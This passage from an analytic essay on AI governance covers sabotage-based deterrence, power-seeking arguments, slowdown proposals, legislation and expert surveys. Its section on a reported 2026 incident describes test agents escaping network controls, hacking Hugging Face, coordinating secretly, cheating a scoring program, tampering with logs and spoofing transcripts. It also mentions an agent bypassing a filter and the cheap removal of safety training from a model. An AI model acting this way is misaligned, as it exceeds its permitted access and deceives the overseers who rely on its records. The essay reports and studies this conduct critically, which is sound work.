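Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a standoff in which the United States and China each hesitate to build superintelligence, expecting the other to sabotage the attempt. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that restrained nuclear powers. If Chinese leaders learned that an American project was close to superintelligence, they would have reason to stop it. The Americans might lose control of it and endanger everyone in China, or keep control and be able to dictate terms to China. American leaders would have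 the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

The argument does not require agreement about alignment, because generals have a reason to disable a rival's project whether they think alignment is easy or impossible. It does require them to agree that superintelligence would bring overwhelming power, so the whole argument depends on the old premise about decisive strategic advantage.

Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden interference with a training run. A state could then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Burying a data centre would offer some protection, but construction might take three to five times as long. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make the standoff safer by telling one another what would provoke each kind of attack, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections that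 distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary AI services. They also want governments to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and to manufacture more of these chips at home.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a moratorium because armies want the same hacking abilities that would trigger a pause, and because nobody had a reliable way to check compliance. MIRI's draft treaty is an attempt to provide those checks. The two groups disagree about whether governments will keep their promises, but they nearly agree about the AI systems themselves. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider loss of control the likely result if people let AI systems conduct AI research at full speed without supervision. They contrast the double-digit percentage risk that officials might accept in a race with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, when scientists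 feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

Barnett and Scher doubt that the standoff would be stable, because companies would need security good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in a rival state's spies and saboteurs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that deterrence would slow AI progress but not permanently halt it. If developers made their systems very hard to cyberattack, states could threaten one another only with missiles.

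The same two philosophers returned to the subject in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026). The paper warns that a country that races risks being overtaken, provoking a war, and losing control of what it builds. Its account of war shows another difficulty with deterrence. Inspectors can count missiles, but tests of AI ability are imprecise, so two governments may reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. A government that overestimates a rival's project might attack a data centre that posed no threat.

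Rendall and colleagues also report doubts that superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any lead. Even if these doubts are correct, war remains a danger, because leaders may act on a mistaken fear of a first strike. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to improve safety and avoid provoking a race.

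### The gap between wanting power and taking all of it

Supporters of a ban and of deterrence both assume that a very capable system may turn against people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines an argument meant to support this assumption. He accepts Bostrom's claim that power helps with almost any goal, but points out that this doesn't mean most agents will pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

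Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove the step mathematically, using a simplified agent that can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or carry on, which leads to one of several. If the values the agent attaches to outcomes are shuffled, most arrangements favour carrying on. Thorstad replies with a parody that replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave once it enters. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. Either the danger has a very easy solution, or the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what a trained system will do. Garfinkel had made a similar point with his example of aeroplane designs.

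This is a good objection to the proof. Thorstad's evidence about real systems is weaker. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But MIRI's researchers had already warned that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes. A conversation also differs from a long task in which the system earns a reward for its results.

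Thorstad concludes that governments' interest in existential risk needs an equally strong argument to support it. It is fair to ask this of anyone who wants to prohibit a technology. The case for less burdensome measures, such as inspections, depends less on such an argument, because a government might want them even if catastrophe were unlikely.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the purpose. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

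OpenAI allowed three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, another research organisation, to spend a total of six days on its premises (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and some 700 had joined the attack. The Redwood researcher's own summary, which has the same title (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days working on ways to make the scoring program accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs.

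noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises METR's conclusion that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Early accounts gave a simpler motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been looking through Hugging Face's data for the answers, and a Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's explanation fits the order of events better, because agents that already had a cheat needed to know whether it would pass.

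There were other cases besides the attack. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot.

Careless containment is the explanation with the most direct evidence. OpenAI had weakened the safeguards and missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Better network isolation might have prevented the attack, whatever the agents were trying to do.

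Carelessness explains why the agents could get out, but it doesn't explain why they tried. OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Nobody had asked the agents to attack another company, but they did it in pursuit of a test score, which is the pattern Bostrom had illustrated with paperclips. In Thorstad's terms, the attack is evidence that capable agents will sometimes pursue power as a means, though it is very little evidence that they would disempower humanity to get more of it, since these agents seem to have been trying only to pass a test.

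The attack also bears on the dispute about gradual progress, since it was the kind of visible early failure that Garfinkel had predicted. But the behaviour behind it had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, which somewhat supports the reply that people might not act on a warning. Future warnings may be harder to interpret, because about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, and developers who rely on such records to supervise agents cannot always trust them.

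Competitive pressure is harder to establish. Under the 2013 race model, a company in a close contest would be expected to accept looser controls, and two rivals had similar failures within months, which suggests a shared cause. But that cause could equally be that this kind of testing is new and difficult. Settling the question would require knowing why staff let the work continue after the first signs, and whether a deadline played a part.

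The outside investigators could not have found out in six days. OpenAI had also asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), which excluded the weeks when the behaviour developed. METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had rewarded the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

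### Reasons to slow down

In July, employees signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, was "starting to happen across the industry". According to the news agency ANI, his three steps were to place independent evaluators inside companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

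A company can take the first step alone, but the other two require rivals to act together, for the reason the race model gives. The first step lets outsiders see danger sooner, but it does not slow anything down unless somebody acts on what they see.

The same month, Hinton, Bengio and others published a paper on an intelligence explosion. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper has more than 20 authors and mentions tentative extrapolations suggesting that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. Good's 1965 argument had become a current concern of some of the most cited scientists in the field and the head of a leading company. The foreign-policy establishment was paying attention too. *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, gives experts' assessments of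 the companies' commitments and the risk to the human race.

Campaigners for a ban thought that pacing AI development was too weak a response. In *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions that matched the urgency. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to impose a ban before another warning.

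On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted stronger safeguards first, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic was moving engineers from improving the model's abilities to protecting it, and continuing smaller research projects that will recover some of the lost time. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public 11 days earlier, and asks who would benefit from regulation. A sceptic could see the announcement as a way to reassure investors or to shape rules that favour Anthropic, though the company could have done either without postponing its main product.

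Six weeks is less than a quarter of the lead that Scher and colleagues thought American companies had over Chinese ones, so an American company could give up that much time and still expect to be ahead. Releases did not stop either. In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi lists new flagship models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in the weeks before the delay.

Amodei now wanted federal law to require risk assessments before a company trains a model, uses it internally or sells it. Auditors would test models, and a regulator could block a release. Within hours Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. That goes much further than anything in OpenAI's 2023 safety framework, but it would still permit superintelligence up to some level, whereas MIRI's treaty is meant to stop development before AI can automate AI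 research. The limits would also require measuring how much smarter than humans a system is, and no accepted test does that.

These proposals rest on overlapping fears, but their authors introduce them in a different order:

| Source | Danger named first | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Scher | AI systems escape human control | An international halt |
| Aguirre, in 2025 | A few companies gain overwhelming power | Limits on computing power, and strict liability |
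| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rival states compete for dominance | Deterrence by threat of sabotage |
| Rendall and colleagues | A rival overtakes the country that races | Cooperation on safety |
| Amodei, as UA.News reports | Biological and cyber threats | Compulsory tests and audits |

The order in which the risks appear does not reliably show which ones worry the authors most. Rendall and colleagues put loss of control third, but call any analysis that ignores it "drastically incomplete". Hendrycks and his co-authors put it last, although they think it could end in extinction. Both groups are writing for people who study war and power, who will find rivalry between states a more familiar starting point.

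### The official response

The US government mostly rejected slowing down. President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also wanted to speed up American innovation and slow down rivals. People can hold this position and still take some dangers seriously, because if a rival would build the same system with less care, a country that slows down gives up its influence and may gain no safety. Even some protesters accept part of this argument. About a hundred people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in November to demand a treaty between the United States and China, according to HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*. One speaker warned that if a single company or country stopped, its competitors would pull ahead, but he concluded that everyone must stop at once.

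On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, so a company cannot be sure that its competitors will bear the same costs.

Officials had begun to use "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the accord's name does not necessarily mean that the government had adopted the field's oldest concern. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* defines "SI" as what people commonly call artificial intelligence. In the same article, Trump describes superintelligence as "almost completely good" and opposes any global regulation of it. According to the US Treasury secretary, Trump and President Xi agreed in November that humans must always take part in military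 decisions made with AI. If both armies keep to it, this agreement addresses a different danger, the automated escalation that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had feared, but neither government put it in a written statement after the talks.

In Congress, supporters of a ban used "superintelligence" in its older sense. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill would also pause systems trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations until the department could review them. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Representative Greg Casar introduced a companion bill in the House.

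The campaign's concerns gained unexpected support on 22 November, when Wang published the essay *Superintelligence is Arriving*. In 2025 he had helped write the case against relying on a moratorium. He now found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are, and he objected to handing society over to AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Wang had asked researchers to leave their "default path", but VOA does not report that he asked for a ban.

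By then the Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections. The two bills were still in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and face a president who opposes them. Landes cautions in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* against reading the election as support for a ban. Voters approved about 33 of some 45 local measures on data centres, but mostly out of concern about electricity costs, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

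## Whether different motives lead to different policies

Voters who restricted data centres because of noise and electricity costs wanted some of the same limits as people who fear superintelligence. Hendrycks and MIRI both fear losing control of AI, but he wants deterrence and MIRI wants a treaty. In these cases, what people fear does not by itself determine what they recommend. *Advanced AI Governance* describes proposals as depending on both a view of the problem and a view of the options, meaning who could act and by what means.

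### Evidence from surveys

Räuker and Aird, of the think tank Rethink Priorities, ran the most relevant survey of the field in October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. They sent questions to 229 people who knew about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. Their *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023) covers 53 goals that are more specific than reducing the risk of an AI accident but less specific than a single project. Respondents rated, from −3 to 3, how they would feel if Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned the survey, spent $5 million a year on each goal for at least five years.

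Aird described the results in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*. Respondents were especially keen on monitoring and securing very large clusters of AI chips, and on government spending on security features in the chips. They also wanted staff at leading companies to take the danger more seriously, better coordination between those companies, and a lower chance of war between great powers. Asked which goals were most polarising, Aird gave examples of unpopular ones, such as more government spending on AI research in general, and described disagreement only in broad terms. The standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of their spread, was about 1.3 points, compared with 2 if people had divided evenly among the seven possible answers. Respondents therefore agreed to some extent, but Aird guessed that one person's first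 choice might be another's twelfth.

Most of these respondents already specialised in existential risk from AI, so the survey mainly shows how far people with broadly similar fears agree about policy. Aird described several competing plans for getting through the dangerous period. An international regime could monitor and enforce limits, or the United States and its allies could impose them. The leading companies could restrain themselves, or one of them could build a modestly capable aligned system and use it to reduce the danger from others. People could also rely on many imperfect safeguards at once. Chip monitoring would help with either of the first two plans, but the American export controls of October 2022 helped an American coalition by keeping more AI capacity in the West and made a treaty harder by raising tension with China. People who feared the same catastrophe could disagree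 about the controls because they disagreed about what governments can achieve.

The survey also asked how likely an existential catastrophe was. This measures how much danger someone sees, but not whether they expect it to come from a misaligned system or a dictator.

Field compared beliefs with a policy preference more directly. He asked experts when people should build AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists, with options ranging from "never" to as fast as possible. He also asked how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly. Those who wanted such AI soon gave an average of 3.4, and those who chose "never" gave 1.8. This difference would be expected if beliefs about control determine policy preferences, but people who want powerful AI soon for other reasons also have a motive to believe that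 it can be turned off. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

Surveys of the public and of officials can hide how motives affect policy preferences. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for banning advanced AI by averaging three answers on a scale from 1 to 7, about AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. Someone who fears superintelligence might answer 7, 7 and 1, while someone who mainly wants to prevent machines from suffering might answer 4, 4 and 7. Both would score 5, even though they most strongly support different bans.

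*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of national security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported the work. Most respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. Those who put it exactly at that level would presumably continue the pursuit. Those who put it higher have a reason to want a change, but this result doesn't show whether they want a treaty, tighter security or a slower national programme.

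### Three policies under five dangers

No survey settles the question, so the table lists what each fear implies for a single centralised AI project, for publishing a model's weights, and for a slowdown that governments enforce by monitoring computing power.

| Main danger | One centralised project | Published weights | Slowdown through computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Helps if it ends the race, but hurts if it starts a bigger one | Hurts once models are capable enough | Helps, if researchers use the time well |
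| Misuse | Helps if security is good | Usually hurts | Helps defenders for a while |
| Seizure of power | Hurts | Helps | Depends on who does the monitoring |
| Gradual disempowerment | Could make a state less dependent on its citizens | Spreads profits but speeds up automation | Only delays it |
| Ordinary harm, such as biased hiring | Little effect, and fewer alternatives | Easier to inspect and to abuse | Little effect |

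Proposals for a centralised project produce the sharpest conflict. In the 2013 race model, bitter rivals who merge no longer have to fear being overtaken, so the joint team can take every precaution it knows of. This argument works only if the project includes every serious competitor. An American project that absorbed only American companies might lead China to speed up. Barnett and Scher, who care most about loss of control, accordingly rated the risk of it as high under a US national project. People who fear loss of control can therefore support an international project while opposing a national one.

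Someone who fears a coup has reason to oppose the merger, because it removes the rival companies whose systems might help to resist one, and employees who object can no longer leave for a competitor. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties, both within and across countries, to keep access to the most advanced AI so that power doesn't concentrate. One expert quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls centralised power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to collect its benefits. If that is right, a project that concentrates power for a few dangerous years may be hard to break up afterwards.

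Suppose two people agree that a merger would halve the chance of losing control and triple the chance of a coup. The first estimates a 20% chance of losing control and a 2% chance of a coup without the merger. The merger would change these to 10% and 6%, reducing the total from 22% to 16%, so she supports it. The second starts with 4% and 5%. The merger would change these to 2% and 15%, raising the total from 9% to 17%, so he opposes it. Here they disagree only because their initial estimates of the two risks differ.

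An international project might satisfy both if several governments had to approve any important instruction to its systems. But such a project would be slow in an emergency, and the race would resume if a member left with the technology.

The other dangers matter less to the choice of whether to merge. A single well-guarded facility is easier to protect from criminals than ten, although a successful theft would give them everything. A government that owned the only project could draw its revenue from AI and depend less on its citizens' work, but it could also share the profits with them. A merger would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased tool, and if every employer used the same project's system, she might face the same bias everywhere.

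### Published weights and monitored chips

For someone worried about criminals, the main problem with published weights is that anybody can retrain the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in retraining, including one in which researchers removed the safety training from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Other researchers did something similar to a closed model through its developer's customisation service, though the developer can at least shut down such a service.

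A person who fears misuse can still accept some model releases. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting published weights. It recommended building the capacity to monitor the risk and to act as models became more capable. Someone who fears criminal misuse could agree with this as long as a model adds little to what criminals can already do, so their policy would depend on measurements of the model as well as on the fear.

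Concern about loss of control leads to a similar answer. Independent researchers can look for unintended goals in a published model without the developer's permission, which is useful while models are weak. But if a published model could resist shutdown, copies might be running on thousands of computers that nobody could find.

Publishing a model's weights looks better to someone who fears a coup, because plotters lose their monopoly and outsiders can search the model for hidden loyalties. Still, MacAskill and Moorhouse's demand for wide access doesn't require publication. A company could sell access to many customers and keep the weights to itself, though it could then cut those customers off in a crisis. For people worried about discrimination, the benefit of publication is that a university can test a model without asking its developer. But an abuser can also remove the filters that stop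 the model from producing fake sexual images of real people.

A slowdown in AI development helps most against loss of control, provided that researchers use the time to make progress on alignment. It helps less against misuse because criminals keep the models they already have, though it gives hospitals and software companies more time to repair their systems before attackers get better models.

How a treaty limiting AI training affects the danger of a coup depends on who the inspectors are. An agency that can monitor every large cluster of chips could stop everyone else's training and secretly exempt a project of its own. People who fear this would want inspectors from several countries, while people who worry about stolen designs would want as few inspectors as possible. Both groups might support the treaty in principle but reject its inspection rules for opposite reasons.

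Limits on training do little to stop gradual disempowerment, since firms can go on replacing workers with models they already have. Someone worried about disempowerment would need rules about which decisions and jobs institutions hand over to AI. Limits on training also do almost nothing about harm from a small hiring tool, although people who live near a planned data centre might welcome them.

### Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

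People with very different fears support some of the same policies. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a survey of 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, sent to 92 experts from those companies, universities and civil society. The 51 who replied overwhelmingly supported outside audits, risk assessments before release and several other practices, according to Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues in *New Survey*. Some of Räuker and Aird's respondents suggested outside audits unprompted, and a better database of AI incidents was one of the more popular goals among them. Narayanan and Kapoor also want incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

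Experts agree less about what they fear. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them, and 23.5% chose the centralisation of power. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threats were not the main worry in a survey of more than 4,000 researchers. Experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations were especially concerned about disruption to jobs, democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them. These surveys covered different people, so we cannot tell from them which fears go with support for audits, but an audit could reveal something relevant to most of these fears.

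The different reasons for supporting whistleblower protections start to conflict when a law must specify who may receive the information. If an engineer learns that her company has secretly trained a military system to obey its chief executive, a law that lets her tell a regulator in confidence would help. But if the head of government is involved, she may need to go to the legislature or the press. A person who fears misuse will hesitate to let her publish technical details, because they might help criminals. The law could protect public disclosure of the plot and require her to report the technical details privately. It would also have to protect her when she reports conduct that is dangerous but legal, as a risky training run may be.

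Incident reporting requires a definition of an incident. For loss of control, the most useful reports may concern near misses, such as an agent that gets around a network filter but does no damage. Only the developer is likely to know about these. For discrimination, the injured person may not know that software made the decision, so the reporting system needs to accept complaints from the public and help people find out what happened. Gradual disempowerment may produce no incidents, so to detect it a government would need regular statistics, such as the share of its revenue that comes from taxes on wages.

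Audits raise the question of who appoints the auditor. CFR's respondents had reason to distrust an auditor that companies choose and pay. A government-appointed auditor avoids that problem, but may be useless if the government plans to abuse the system. Several independent auditors would address both concerns but would cost more.

These disagreements are easier to settle than the dispute over a single project because the measures mostly produce information. A person can support an audit without knowing which danger it will reveal, but needs much more confidence about which danger is greatest to support shutting down a company or merging it with its rival.

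### Whether the policy comes first

People may instead choose a policy or an ally first, and then emphasise the risk that justifies the choice. Critics of the 2023 open letters suspected this. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts that some accused prominent signatories of trying to "moat out" their competitors for financial gain. Others noted that some signatories ran AI companies and could have paused development themselves. This second argument is stronger because it compares what signatories said with what they did, but a sincere executive who believes in the race model might also refuse to stop alone.

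Companies' positions on publishing model weights also match their commercial interests fairly well. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Anthropic and OpenAI favour keeping the most advanced models closed, while Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face favour openness. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models, whereas Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs a published model. But people who feared misuse may have chosen to work at companies that keep their weights closed, in which case their fear came before their commercial interest.

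Political values can also shape both what a person fears and which policies they support. In the texts that Oldenburg and Papyshev compare, Andreessen treats success in markets as a sign of merit and dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists". He rates the danger of AI as low and opposes regulation, but a single manifesto is not enough to tell which view came first.

A less cynical explanation is that people choose a policy partly because governments are ready to consider it, without inventing a fear to defend it. Aird thought it reasonable to give some weight to such policies. Aird's interviewer wondered whether respondents liked chip policies because chips were in the news. Aird answered that researchers at a conference in September 2022, a month before the export controls, were already enthusiastic about chip policies. This is some evidence against the interviewer's suggestion, but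 it relies on Aird's memory, and chips may already have been in the news because the United States had passed a major law on chip manufacturing that August.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask the same people every year what they fear and which policies they recommend. If fear comes first, changes in people's estimates of a risk should usually precede changes in what they recommend, and some people should abandon a policy when the danger that motivated it shrinks. Keeping the policy and finding a new danger each time would look more like the justification drift Garfinkel warned about. Recommendations that hurt the person making them are also informative. A chip manufacturer asking for strict limits on data centres would be better evidence of sincere fear than a company asking for rules its competitors cannot afford.

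Experiments could test the direction of causation more directly. Field randomly assigned experts to read one of four texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk, and measured their beliefs before and after. A similar study could also measure which policies participants supported. If the warning changed both their fears and the policies they supported, that would be evidence that fear can affect policy views.

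The opposite experiment would describe the same danger to everyone, but tell half that the remedy is strict government control of computing power and the other half that it is private insurance. If people who dislike regulation considered the danger smaller when the remedy was government control, their view of the policy would be affecting their judgment of the danger.
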